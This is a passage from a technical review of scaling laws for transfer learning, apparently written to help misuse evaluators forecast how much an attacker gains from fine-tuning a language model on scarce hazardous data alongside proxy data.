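Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the curves differ by at most about 0.005. On a test with 500 questions, sampling error alone would be about 0.015, so an evaluator could not tell the curves apart. By a million examples, one curve's error is twice the other's.

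The curves look alike because a floor bends the curve only slightly on logarithmic axes, which is hard to see over a tenfold range. The evaluator would need a much longer curve or a much larger test to tell them apart. Her forecast depends more on whether she fits a floor than on anything she can see in the data.

### A law for mixing real and surrogate data

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, studied developers who have a little real data and can cheaply get more from somewhere else. They give the surrogate data a weight w in training and the real data a weight 1 − w. Their formula for the error on real data is

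R − R* ≈ w²F + [ w²(S(n) − F)^(1/β) + (1 − w)² T(m)^(1/β) ]^β

R* is the lowest achievable error. S(n) is the excess error after training on n surrogate examples alone, and it approaches a floor F as n grows. T(m) is the excess error after training on m real examples alone. The exponent β determines how quickly error falls with more data. Setting w to 0 gives T(m), and setting it to 1 gives S(n).

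They derived the formula for several simple statistical problems. The easiest is estimating the average of a set of measurements, each consisting of k numbers with a variance of 1, when the surrogate average is wrong by a squared distance of F. With the best weight, their result implies that n surrogate measurements are worth

k / (F + k/n)

real ones. If k is 100 and F is 0.1, a thousand surrogate measurements are worth 500 real ones and 10,000 are worth 909, but no number of them is worth more than 1,000. This is how a floor looks in units of data. Under a transfer exponent the equivalent amount of target data grows for ever, however slowly, but with a floor it levels off.

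The value never falls below zero, so even unrelated surrogate data helps a little if the developer chooses the weight well. But simply pooling the two datasets can do harm. In this example, 2,000 real measurements alone give a squared error of 0.05. Pooling them with a million surrogate measurements roughly doubles that error, while the best weighting lowers it to 0.033. Pooling can fail badly even without a floor. In their follow-up, Hanneke and Kpotufe construct two domains with the same best rule, in which a large, noisy source dataset outweighs the target data and leaves an excess error of at least 25%. An attacker who carelessly mixes hazardous and harmless data may therefore end up with a weaker model than one who weights them well.

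#### Tests of the law

Jain and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data and on three kinds of real data:

- film reviews from IMDB, with either film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads as the surrogate, where the model had to judge whether a review was positive;
- small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), with photographs from a hundred other categories (CIFAR-100) as the surrogate;
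- gene activity and survival in female cancer patients, with male patients as the surrogate.

For each pair, they fitted learning curves to the real data alone and the surrogate data alone. They then used the formula to predict the error for mixtures with different weights, and compared the predictions with the average of ten training runs. The formula generally predicted well how the error changed with the weight, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to data size. But they put the measured values of S(n) and T(m) into each prediction, so this doesn't test extrapolation.

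The photograph test also used surrogate data that contained some information from the target. The CIFAR-100 images had no suitable labels, so Jain and colleagues labelled them using a model trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

With a simple classifier, the fitted floor was 0.148 for film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes but only 0.101 for book reviews. Surprisingly, the surrogate on a different subject was better, possibly because the book reviews all had either one star or five, which makes their labels unusually clear. But 0.101 may be a misprint, because it is also the fitted value of R*. The two values also match in the cancer experiment, where both are 0.29. Adding them would give an error of 0.58, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

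#### One exponent or two

The formula uses the same β for both kinds of data, so without a floor, each surrogate example would be worth a fixed number of real ones regardless of the amount of data, which corresponds to ρ = 1. Jain and colleagues therefore attribute the lasting difference between the domains to the floor, whereas in the original definition of ρ it comes from the exponent.

They acknowledge that the two exponents often differ in practice. In those cases they used the exponent from the real data, which seemed to work reasonably well, but they expect the formula to become inaccurate if the difference is large. This is a serious limitation for a misuse evaluator because, as with the transfer-gap formula, she can't measure β without training on hazardous data. If she uses the exponent from her proxy curve instead, she is assuming that hazardous data has the same exponent, which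 is what she needs to find out.

### Theory for pretrained models

Many theoretical results on pretraining are additive bounds, like those that preceded Mikami and colleagues' formula. These bounds fix the exponent on target data, so under them, more pretraining never makes the model better at learning from target data. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, looked for conditions under which more pretraining does improve this learning.

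Their condition, which they call caulkability, is that a small extra function, or adapter, inserted between the lower and upper parts of the pretrained model is enough to produce the right answers on the target task. If more pretraining data makes a simpler adapter sufficient, the error falls faster as target data grows. In the most favourable version of their theorem, the error falls as m^(−2s/(2s + 1)), where m is the number of target examples and a larger s means a simpler class of adapters. If pretraining raises s from 0.5 to 2, the exponent goes from −0.5 to −0.8. With 10,000 target examples and ignoring constants, the error would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0006.

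If real models behave this way, a learning curve measured on an older base model would underestimate how much an attacker with a newer one gains from each increase in hazardous data. But there is little evidence that they do. Fukuchi and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient, but not that ordinary pretraining satisfies it, and they leave open how to build a model that does. In their two experiments, one on image classification and one on adding vision to a language model, larger pretrained networks did well with shallower adapters. However, each experiment compared only two sizes of network, and the theorem concerns the amount of pretraining data. Liew and Kato's measurements on language models suggest the opposite, since more first-stage data made the second-stage curve flatter.

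Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, analyse a simpler model in more detail. The learner first fits a linear formula to source data, then refits it to target data with a penalty for moving away from the source solution. The same coefficients are correct in both domains, so there is no floor. The domains differ in how much their inputs vary in each direction. The variance in the k-th direction is proportional to k^(−a) in the source and k^(−b) in the target.

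They find a regime in which the two datasets together give a better exponent than either alone. In one of their simulated settings, a = 2 and b = 6. If the learner has 10,000 target examples and 1,000 source examples, their rates imply (ignoring constants) that the source data alone is worth about 2,600 target examples. Together, the datasets are worth about 18,700, well above the 12,600 from adding their separate values. The combination helps because the target inputs vary almost entirely in the first direction, so the target data determines the first coefficient well, while the more varied source data gives better estimates of the others.

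The result is consistent with Hanneke and Kpotufe's guarantee, which covers the least favourable pair of domains for a given ρ. Some pairs can do better, and an evaluator who adds up the effective amounts of data could then underestimate the attacker. But this regime occurs only when b exceeds a by more than 1 and the source dataset is smaller than the target dataset. An attacker is much more likely to have plenty of harmless data and little hazardous data, and in this model, combining the two would then not improve the exponent.

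Shabanzadeh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on educational web text and then on Python. With a fixed amount of web text, pretraining helped most when there was little Python, and models trained on Python alone gradually caught up, as in the 2021 experiments. When the amounts of web text and Python grew together, the pretrained model's loss could at first fall faster than the loss of models trained on either alone. That advantage weakened when the models made several passes over the Python, so part of it came from stopping training early.

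### Why a learner can adapt and a forecaster cannot

A learner doesn't need to know ρ to get the best guarantee. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method first finds all the rules whose error on the target examples is so close to the lowest that chance could explain the difference. It then picks the one with the lowest error on the source examples. Informative source data narrows the choice further, and the first step limits the damage that misleading source data can do. Cai and Wei also give a method that adapts to unknown values of their constants.

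Both methods rely on labelled target data. A forecaster without any cannot carry out the first step and has no substitute for it. The definition of ρ involves the error of every rule on the target, so measurements on the source alone are compatible with any value of ρ. The follow-up paper by Hanneke and Kpotufe cites a theorem that source data can be useless without labelled target data if the best rules for the two domains differ even slightly.

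Combining many proxy datasets doesn't solve the problem. The same paper shows that when many sources each have only a few noisy examples, no learner can guarantee a better rate than it would get from its target data alone. This holds even if the same rule is best everywhere, because the learner can't distinguish the good sources from the bad ones. But a learner given a ranking of the sources by closeness to the target can reach any desired accuracy with enough sources. Experts in a hazardous field might be able to roughly rank proxy datasets without releasing any hazardous data, although closeness here means a low ρ, which may not match their sense of which subjects are similar.

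Hazardous questions without answers would also help somewhat. In another procedure from the first paper, the learner finds all the rules that fit the source data about equally well and checks whether they give the same answers to unlabelled target inputs. If the rules nearly always agree, and the same rule is best in both domains, the source data is sufficient. An evaluator could try something similar by training several models on proxy data and comparing their answers to hazardous questions. Wide disagreement would suggest that the proxy data doesn't determine the answers to those questions, so target data might add a lot. Agreement would be less informative, since the models could all have learned the same wrong answers.

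An evaluator who also has answers for the hazardous test, to be used only for testing, could try to estimate ρ from her own models. She would add proxy data and plot the models' excess error on the hazardous test against their excess error on the proxy test. On logarithmic axes, the slope would be about 1/ρ if the bound in the definition is nearly tight for those models. She would need to know the lowest achievable error on the hazardous test to calculate the excess error, and she could still mistake an error floor for a large ρ. She would also have to train on at least some target data to find the constant that converts n^(1/ρ) into a number of examples. None of these theorems guarantees that a constant measured on harmless domains would apply to hazardous ones.

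## Carrying a learning curve from one domain to another

An evaluator who can't train on hazardous data has to base part of her forecast on other domains. She can reuse a coefficient measured in those domains, such as the exponent a in the 2021 law, which determines how D_T grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. Or she can use a method designed to predict a new domain's learning curve from a few measurements in that domain. Reusing a coefficient is safe only if it takes similar values wherever researchers have measured it.

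### Whether the 2021 law holds elsewhere

#### From English to other languages

The most direct follow-up, also from 2021, kept English as the source and replaced Python with German, Spanish and Chinese. The models were transformers with 3.3 million to 124 million parameters, pretrained on 26 billion tokens of English web text and fine-tuned on datasets spanning six orders of magnitude in size. Models trained from scratch on the same datasets served as the baseline. As with Python, pretraining helped larger models more, and it helped less as the fine-tuning data grew.

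For a model with 16 million parameters and 8,000 tokens of fine-tuning data, D_T was largest for German, then Spanish, then Chinese, which matches how closely each language is related to English. English pretraining kept helping with Spanish up to about 100 million tokens, but with Chinese only up to about 10 million. Someone who assumed that Chinese would behave like Spanish would have overestimated the number of tokens at which the benefit ends by a factor of ten.

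Part of the difference may come from the tokenizer and the text sources rather than the languages themselves. All the models used a tokenizer built for English, which breaks Chinese into many more pieces. The Chinese text also came from a question-and-answer site, while the German and Spanish text came from a general web crawl. An evaluator comparing proxy data with hazardous data would have the same difficulty, because two datasets rarely differ only in subject.

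#### From one set of heart recordings to another

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the 2021 law to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They pretrained transformers on 2.3 million recordings labelled for six abnormalities, fine-tuned them on other labelled datasets, and compared them with models trained from scratch. The law has the same form, but D_F and D_T are counted in recordings instead of characters.

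They report values of a for four of their six tasks. Three involve heart rhythms and similar abnormalities, which are close to the pretraining task. The fourth, EchoNext, involves detecting structural heart disease, which doctors normally diagnose with ultrasound. The table compares these values with those for Python. The last column shows how the ratio D_T / D_F, roughly the effective data multiplier, changes when there is ten times more target data.

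| Target | Size of target dataset | a | Effect on D_T / D_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, after text | 22 billion characters | 0.18 | divides it by 6.6 |
| Python, after text and code | 22 billion characters | 0.096 | divides it by 8.0 |
| CPSC2018 | 6,877 recordings | 1.78 | multiplies it by 6.0 |
| PTB-XL (rhythm) | 21,799 recordings | 1.85 | multiplies it by 7.1 |
| CSN | 45,152 recordings | 2.59 | multiplies it by 39 |
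| EchoNext | 100,000 recordings | 0.42 | divides it by 3.8 |

These exponents imply effects that differ in direction as well as size. Suppose an evaluator knows the ratio for a small target dataset and wants to forecast it for an attacker with 100 times as much data. With a = 0.18 she would divide the ratio by 44, and with a = 1.78 she would multiply it by 36, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1,600.

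Hernandez and colleagues took a small value of a as a sign that the source is close to the target, whereas Li and colleagues took a large value as a sign of closeness, because a was above 1 for the three tasks that resemble their pretraining task and smallest for the one that doesn't. The exponent on model size also differed, at 0.38 for Python but negative for all the heart tasks. A negative exponent would mean that larger models gained less effective data from pretraining.

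#### Why a can be above or below 1

Both interpretations can be right, because a depends on the slopes of two curves. Suppose that, over the range of interest, reducible loss falls as D^(−s) for a model trained from scratch and as D_F^(−t) for a pretrained one, with the same floor. Setting the two losses equal gives

D_E ∝ D_F^(t/s)

When nearly all the effective data comes from transfer, D_T is close to D_E, so a is about t/s. The fine-tuning curve was less than a fifth as steep as the from-scratch curve for Python after text, and 1.78 times as steep for CPSC2018. The transfer-gap formula gives parallel lines, which corresponds to a = 1.

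A source domain close to the target can therefore raise or lower *a*. If the source leaves the model little to learn about the target, the fine-tuning curve is flat and *a* is small. If it helps the model learn quickly from data that barely helps a model trained from scratch, *a* is large. An evaluator who doesn't know which is happening can't choose a value of *a* from how similar two domains seem.

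The small, labelled datasets in the heart study probably explain much of why a is above 1. A few thousand recordings may leave a transformer trained from scratch on the flat early part of its learning curve, which makes s small. In a separate benchmark, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer from scratch to identify rhythms in PTB-XL, and it scored 0.725 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. InceptionTime, a convolutional network also trained from scratch, scored 0.962, and HeartLang, a pretrained transformer, scored 0.932. Pretraining seems to replace a lot of data when the baseline is this weak, but a better choice of network would have made that data unnecessary.

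The output layer may also matter. A heart model needs a new output layer for each task because the labels differ, and with very few examples this layer can't make much use of what the rest of the network has learned. The model's performance could then improve rapidly as examples accumulate, which would make t large. A language model fine-tuned on Python keeps its output layer, so it can use its earlier training from the first token.

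But dataset size can't be the whole explanation. Among the three rhythm tasks, the value of a rises with dataset size, whereas it would fall if small datasets were the only cause. EchoNext is the largest dataset and has the lowest value, but it also differs most from the pretraining task. Li and colleagues estimated a from randomly chosen points on smoothed curves and give no error bars, so the differences between the four tasks may partly be noise.

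Fine-tuning a language model on hazardous documents, as an attacker would, is closer to the Python experiment, so 0.18 is a more reasonable starting point than 1.78, but it is still a guess. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning curves for language models can start flat and steepen later, so the value of a could be much higher over some ranges of data than others, even for a single pair of domains.

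#### Exponents for different tasks

The heart experiments also show how much the exponent on pretraining data varies by task and training method. Li and colleagues trained more than 120 models on different amounts of the same recordings, then kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it for each new task. For transformers pretrained on the six labels, the exponent was 0.024 for rhythms in PTB-XL, 0.013 for CSN, 0.011 for predicting deaths and 0.004 for EchoNext.

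They also pretrained transformers without labels, by hiding parts of each recording and training the model to fill them in. This raised the exponent for EchoNext to 0.366, from 0.004 with labels. If these exponents hold, ten times more pretraining data would lower the reducible loss by about 1% with labels and 57% without them.

The measured losses differ much less than the exponents. Between the smallest and largest amounts of pretraining data, the best loss on EchoNext fell from 0.235 to 0.225 with labels and from 0.239 to 0.218 without. The exponents differ by a factor of 90, but the total improvements differ by a factor of only about two. This is possible because each fit also estimates a floor on the loss, and a curve with a low floor and a tiny exponent can look much like one with a high floor and a larger exponent. Comparing exponents between domains can therefore make their curves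 seem much more different than they are, at least within the measured range.

#### Particle collisions

In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) changed what the pretraining data contained while keeping its amount constant. Their models classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Each pretrained model was trained on about 25.6 million simulated jets, then fine-tuned to sort a different set of jets into ten types. The models had between about 3,000 and 10.5 million parameters, and the researchers repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds.

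They did not measure D_T. They asked how a developer with a growing budget for fine-tuning should divide it between a larger model and more data. The best model size and the best dataset size each grew as a power of the compute, and the table converts these powers into the growth for ten times more compute:

| Pretraining data | Growth in best model size | Growth in best dataset size |
|---|---|---|
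| None | 3.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Ordinary jets, from light quarks and gluons | 3.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Ordinary jets and two-way decays | 1.8 times | 5.4 times |
| Ordinary jets and three- or four-way decays | 1.9 times | 5.2 times |
| All of these | 1.7 times | 6.0 times |

The decays are those of hypothetical heavy particles, whose jets split into several branches. Most of the ten types in the target task also have several branches, unlike ordinary jets. Pretraining on ordinary jets lowered the loss but hardly changed the best division of compute, whereas adding the branching jets changed that division a lot. Uslu and colleagues point out that the branching jets made the data both more varied and more similar to the target, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

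The published uncertainties, 0.005 or less on each exponent, are too small because they come only from resampling the test data. A second fitting method changed the model-size exponent for ordinary jets from 0.526 to 0.425. But both methods show a large shift when branching jets are added to the ordinary ones, so the main result seems sound.

This suggests that proxy data from the same field as the target may not be enough. Every pretraining set consisted of simulated particle jets, but only some contained the structure that the target task depended on. The shape of the target's learning curve can also depend on how well the source matches the target, so an evaluator can't safely assume that a better or worse proxy would only move the curve up or down.

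### Giving each domain its own coefficient

A second approach is to measure a new domain cheaply and use the result to choose its curve. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, developed a method of this kind for continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a mixture of general text and text from one domain. They wanted to find the best mixture without trying many of them. Their Cross-Domain D-CPT Law is

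L = E + A / N^q + B · r^η / D^β + C / (r + ε)^γ + F / K^μ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the continued pretraining. If L is the loss on text from the new domain, r is that domain's share of the mixture. K, the domain coefficient, is the only quantity that describes the domain. The other symbols are constants with the same values in every domain.

The domain coefficient combines two measurements from the start of training:

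K = w₁ / k₁ + w₂ · k₂

k₁ is the loss near the start, and k₂ is how far the loss falls during the first 5,000 training steps. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from fitting the law to other domains. A domain with a low starting loss and a rapid early fall has a high K, so the law predicts a lower loss for it.

#### How well it predicts unseen domains

Que and colleagues trained three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. They used nine mixtures and up to 26 billion tokens. To test the law on new domains, they fitted it to four of the six and predicted the other two, for all 15 ways of choosing the pairs. They compared four versions of K, measuring accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the measured losses that the predictions account for:

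| What K includes | R², all six domains fitted | R², two unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | 0.946 | 0.586 |
| Early fall in loss | 0.853 | 0.587 |
| Both | 0.992 | 0.861 |
| Both, and how the rate of fall changes | 0.993 | 0.676 |

The formula above, which uses both measurements, left less than 1% of the variation unexplained in the domains used to fit it, but about 14% in unseen domains. The most detailed version fitted the six domains slightly better but predicted unseen ones much worse. Four domains are probably too few to determine three weights reliably, and an evaluator who used more features to describe her proxy and target domains could easily overfit in the same way.

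Even an R² of 0.861 may be only weak evidence that the predicted curves have the right shape. In examples with the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 1.73 for chemistry and 0.73 for music. But with the amount of music text fixed at 5 billion tokens, changing its share from 20% to 80% moved the loss by less than 0.02. If R² is calculated over both unseen domains together, a prediction could score well by getting each domain's general level of loss right, even if it were wrong about the effect of more data.

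#### What the domain coefficient cannot change

The law's form makes this a serious problem for forecasting an attacker's gain. K appears only in the last term, which is added to the rest. For a given model and mixture, increasing the data from D₁ to D₂ lowers the loss by

B · r^η · (D₁^(−β) − D₂^(−β))

K cancels out, so the predicted fall is the same in every domain. Domains can start at different levels, but their curves are parallel on a non-logarithmic plot. The law's predictions for a new domain therefore assume that extra data helps as much there as in any other domain.

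This assumption conflicts with how the researchers calculate K. They include the early fall in loss because it differs between domains, yet for a given model and mixture, the finished law predicts the same fall in every domain between any two points in training. The assumption also fails badly for Barnett's five datasets. With his fitted constants, increasing the fine-tuning data from 10 to 1,000 tokens lowers the fully pretrained model's loss by 0.85 on the fictional encyclopedia but only 0.04 on the mathematics papers.

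A related problem arises when the mixture contains no target data. With r = 0, the term containing D disappears, so the predicted loss on the target stays the same however much the model trains on other material. The law therefore can't represent any benefit from proxy data when an evaluator trains on nothing else. In experiments with mixtures containing 5% or less general text, Que and colleagues found that the loss on general text rose with more training because the model was forgetting. They warn that the law predicts poorly for such small shares.

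#### A version based on data equivalents

One of the formulas that Que and colleagues rejected is much closer to effective data transferred:

L = E + A / N^q + B / (r · D + (1 − r) · σ)^β

Here r · D is the amount of text from the domain of interest. The term (1 − r) · σ converts the rest of the mixture into an equivalent amount of text from that domain, at most σ tokens. If σ were 1 billion and half the mixture were general text, the general text would count as 500 million tokens of domain text.

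This version fitted worst of the five they tried. Its R² on domain text was 0.951, compared with 0.980 for the version they chose. A somewhat worse fit is unsurprising, because this version has six constants to fit and the chosen one has nine. But it also predicted worse when they fitted each formula to two model sizes and tested it on the third, with an R² of 0.826 compared with 0.952. Extra constants usually help less in a test like this, so the simpler formula probably leaves out a real effect.

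That doesn't rule out data equivalents in general. This formula credits general text for its share of the mixture, not its amount, so a thousand tokens could receive the same credit as a billion. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, D_T grew with the amount of fine-tuning data. The result does show that a single constant amount of equivalent data is too crude, even for harmless domains where researchers can measure everything.

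The cross-domain law also needs a lot of target data. The 5,000 steps used to calculate K amount to about 660 million tokens, roughly the length of several thousand books, although some of that may be general text. The method offers a small saving to a developer with billions of tokens of legal documents, but it is useless to an evaluator with only a few hazardous excerpts.

### Predicting one loss from another

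Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a direct relationship between the losses of models trained on different datasets. They compared pairs of models with the same number of parameters and the same number of training tokens. If L₀ is the loss of a model trained and tested on the first dataset and L₁ is the loss of its partner on the second, they found that

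L₁ ≈ c · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ and E₁ are the loss floors for the two datasets, and c and κ are constants for the pair. The formula turns each point on one learning curve into a point on the other. Unlike K in the previous law, c changes how much extra data helps. If κ is 1 and c is 2, any increase in data that lowers the first loss by 0.1 lowers the second by 0.2.

The experiments used six datasets, ranging from general web pages to mathematics and computer code. For each dataset, the researchers trained 88 models from scratch, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The fitted relationships usually extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters, which used 20 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit.

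The values of κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. Since κ multiplies the exponent on data, the exponents for any two datasets differed by no more than about 13%, even between code and ordinary web text. This is the best evidence for borrowing an exponent from another domain, though it comes from models trained from scratch.

The constant c varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. On the invented curve from the start, where ten times more data halves the reducible loss, a c of 1.72 would require about six times as much data to reach the same reducible loss. Two domains can therefore have almost identical exponents and still need very different amounts of data.

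#### Testing on data the model never trained on

The researchers also compared one model's loss on its own dataset with its loss on a different one. This is what an evaluator measures when she trains on proxy data and tests on hazardous text. A relationship of the same form held, with a different floor:

L₁ ≈ c · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

E₁|₀ is the loss that the best possible model of the first dataset would have on the second. It was often well above the floor for a model trained directly on the second dataset. When models were trained on web text with little code, further improvement on that text brought less and less improvement on code. These transfer floors appeared even between datasets that looked similar, and they resemble the floor in learning theory that source data can't lower.

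κ varied more in this kind of comparison than it did for text datasets, where its range was narrow. Li and colleagues fitted the same formula to their heart models and found average values of κ from 0.13 to 0.47, depending on the type of network and how they pretrained it. Halving the reducible loss on the pretraining data lowers the reducible loss on a new task by only 9% when κ is 0.13, and by 28% when it is 0.47.

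#### How accurate it is with a few target runs

Suppose a developer has a full set of 88 models for one dataset but only eight small ones for another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this case by using the eight to fit c, κ and E₁, then translating the first dataset's learning curve into one for the second. The translated curves had an average R² of 0.986 to 0.991 on all 88 models for the second dataset, almost as good as curves fitted to all 88. Curves fitted to the eight small models alone had an R² of 0.450 to 0.975.

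A harder task was to predict how a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on a new dataset would do on multiple-choice tests, measured by its loss on the correct answer. The researchers had eight small models trained on the new dataset and a large model trained on a different one. One method is to assume that both datasets give the same result, as an evaluator does if she takes a proxy result at face value. This method's average error was 9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, and 25% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

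Using the first model's training loss to make the prediction reduced these errors to 1.6% and 10%. But on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, simply extending the results of the eight small models was slightly more accurate, with an error of 5.9% compared with 6.4%.

Training eight small models still requires a lot of text. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest compute budget in the experiments is enough to train a model with roughly 40 million parameters on about 800 million tokens. The models can share the same text, but the total is still similar to what the D-CPT method needs. The comparison that trains models on one dataset and tests them on another needs only test data from the target, but it can't predict what training on the target would add, because every model has trained only on the source.

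#### Why pretraining complicates the translation

The study deliberately excludes fine-tuning, and there is reason to doubt that its formula would work as well there. The formula implies that, for a fixed compute budget, the best model size is the same for every dataset. This follows because, if one loss always falls when the other does, the model with the lowest loss on the first dataset must be paired with the model with the lowest loss on the second.

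Uslu and colleagues found that the best model size after pretraining depended strongly on what the pretraining data contained, so no formula that always maps a lower loss on one fine-tuning curve to a lower loss on another could connect the curves across all model sizes. They varied the pretraining data for a fixed target, whereas an evaluator varies the target for a fixed pretrained model. Changing either one changes how well the pretraining data matches the target, so the same difficulty could easily arise.

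The problem is less severe if the evaluator and the attacker use the same model, because the evaluator then doesn't need a formula that works across model sizes. But the relationship between the two curves must still be simple enough to estimate from very little target data.

### Calibrating a proxy curve with a small target sample

If κ were exactly 1 for fine-tuning as well, an evaluator could estimate c from a single small target sample. She would fine-tune on two amounts of target data and the same two amounts of proxy data, then compare the falls in loss. Both floors cancel, leaving

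c = (fall in target loss) / (fall in proxy loss)

She could then multiply any further fall on the proxy curve by c to predict the corresponding fall on the target curve. Nobody appears to have tested this method for hazardous domains, but it would need far less target data than either of the methods above.

Suppose the proxy follows the invented curve, so its loss falls by 0.8 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Over the same range, the target loss falls by 0.4, which gives c = 0.5. The proxy loss falls by another 0.7 between 10,000 and 10 million tokens, so the evaluator predicts a further fall of 0.35 for an attacker with 10 million target tokens. The table shows the true fall if κ has a different value:

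| True κ | Further fall in target loss | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.00 | 2.9 times as large |
| 0.47 | 0.65 | 1.9 times as large |
| 0.88 | 0.40 | 1.1 times as large |
| 1 | 0.35 | correct |
| 1.13 | 0.30 | 0.9 times as large |

If κ stays within the range that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found for text datasets, the error is at most about 15%. With the values from the heart study, the evaluator would understate the attacker's further gain by a factor of two to three. Those values describe a different kind of comparison, so they are better treated as a warning than as an estimate of the error.

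The evaluator could narrow the range by measuring κ for fine-tuning in many pairs of harmless domains that differ in the same ways as her proxy and target. She still could not tell from two target measurements where her own pair falls in that range, and a third would help only if the measurements then covered a wide enough span of data to show the curves diverging.

The early fall in loss must also come from the same kind of learning as the later fall. If the first 10,000 target tokens mainly teach the model the documents' layout and vocabulary, c will reflect how unfamiliar the documents look rather than how much hazardous knowledge they contain. Starting the comparison after this adjustment would give a more useful c but require the evaluator to train on more hazardous data.

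## Extrapolating beyond the measured range, in loss and in task scores

Even if an evaluator has a small sample of target data and has measured a few points on the target's own learning curve, she still has to make two predictions. She has to extend the curve to the amount of data an attacker might have, and then estimate what the resulting loss means for his chances of completing a dangerous task. Any error in the first prediction carries over into the second.

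### From a small dataset to a large one

#### Why a good fit is not a good forecast

As the earlier pair of curves with and without a floor showed, a curve can pass close to every measured point and still be wrong further out. Even a small error in the floor is enough. Take the invented curve from the start again, measured at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, with its true floor of 1.0. The table shows what the evaluator would forecast if she assumed a floor, subtracted it and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

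| Assumed floor | Largest miss on the three measured points | Forecast for 1 million tokens | Forecast for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 (correct) | 0 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

All three would look like excellent fits, especially with some noise in the measurements. But the true curve reaches 1.16 at about 2 million tokens, so an evaluator who assumed a floor of 1.1 would overestimate the data an attacker needs by a factor of five. An evaluator who assumed a floor of 0.9 would underestimate it, since the true curve doesn't reach 1.05 until about 100 million tokens.

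Even when the floor is known, uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the widening is proportional to the logarithm of the distance extrapolated. If β is 0.30 ± 0.03, the forecast of reducible loss could be off in either direction by about 7% at ten times the largest measured dataset, 15% at a hundred times and 20% or more at a thousand times.

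The usual check is a held-out extrapolation test like Barnett's, in which the experimenter fits the formula to the smaller runs and checks how well it predicts the larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a law by how well it predicts held-out runs at the scale where someone will make a decision. It also recommends looking for a pattern in the errors, because a formula that is too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends probably leaves something out. Both wrong floors in the table produce a pattern of this general kind, but ordinary noise could easily hide errors of 0.01 or 0.02.

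A scaling law can also fit one set of tests too closely. To check for this, *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) leaves out one test dataset at a time, chooses the best models using up to 20 of the others, and measures how those models do on the one left out. It concludes that a low fitting error isn't enough to make a scaling law reliable. An evaluator with only one or two hazardous tests couldn't run this check.

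She could hold out her largest run to test the extrapolation. With 10,000 target tokens, she could fit a curve to runs of up to 1,000 tokens and see whether it predicts the result at 10,000. If the prediction is accurate, that would be reassuring about extrapolating to 100,000 tokens, but much less so about an attacker with 10 million tokens.

#### Curves that bend or get worse

All of this assumes the curve keeps its shape. Fine-tuning curves can start flat and steepen later, as Lin and colleagues found, and other learning curves are sometimes more irregular. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained 28 kinds of learning algorithm on 265 tabular datasets (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). They measured the error rate at many closely spaced training-set sizes, with 25 repeats. They call a curve well-behaved if more data never increases the error and each addition helps less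 than the one before.

About 14% of the curves broke at least one of these rules by more than chance would easily explain. In about 7%, the error fell and then rose without recovering, a pattern called dipping. In about 4%, it rose to a peak and then fell again. Some curves for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, improved suddenly after a long stretch of little progress. In an earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many training-set sizes, the same tests found violations in only about 8% of curves. An evaluator who measures three or four points could easily miss a bend.

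The rate varied widely by algorithm, at 1.5% for decision trees, 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Putting the input features on a common scale fixed most of the perceptrons' problems, and some of their peaks came from an interaction between batch size and training set size. Yan and colleagues also used default training settings throughout. None of the algorithms was a pretrained language model, so 14% isn't a usable estimate of the chance that a hazardous fine-tuning curve will be ill-behaved, but it is still a good reason not to assume a smooth curve. Even within the measured range, the typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger for ill-behaved curves than for well-behaved ones.

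One response is to use a formula that can bend. In 2023 Caballero and others proposed Broken Neural Scaling Laws, which join several power laws smoothly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried a version with one bend to describe how a model's accuracy Q depends on its training compute C:

Q = a + b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

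The part of the formula after a follows a power law with exponent −c₀ far below d and −(c₀ + c₁) far above d. The constant f determines how gradual the change is.

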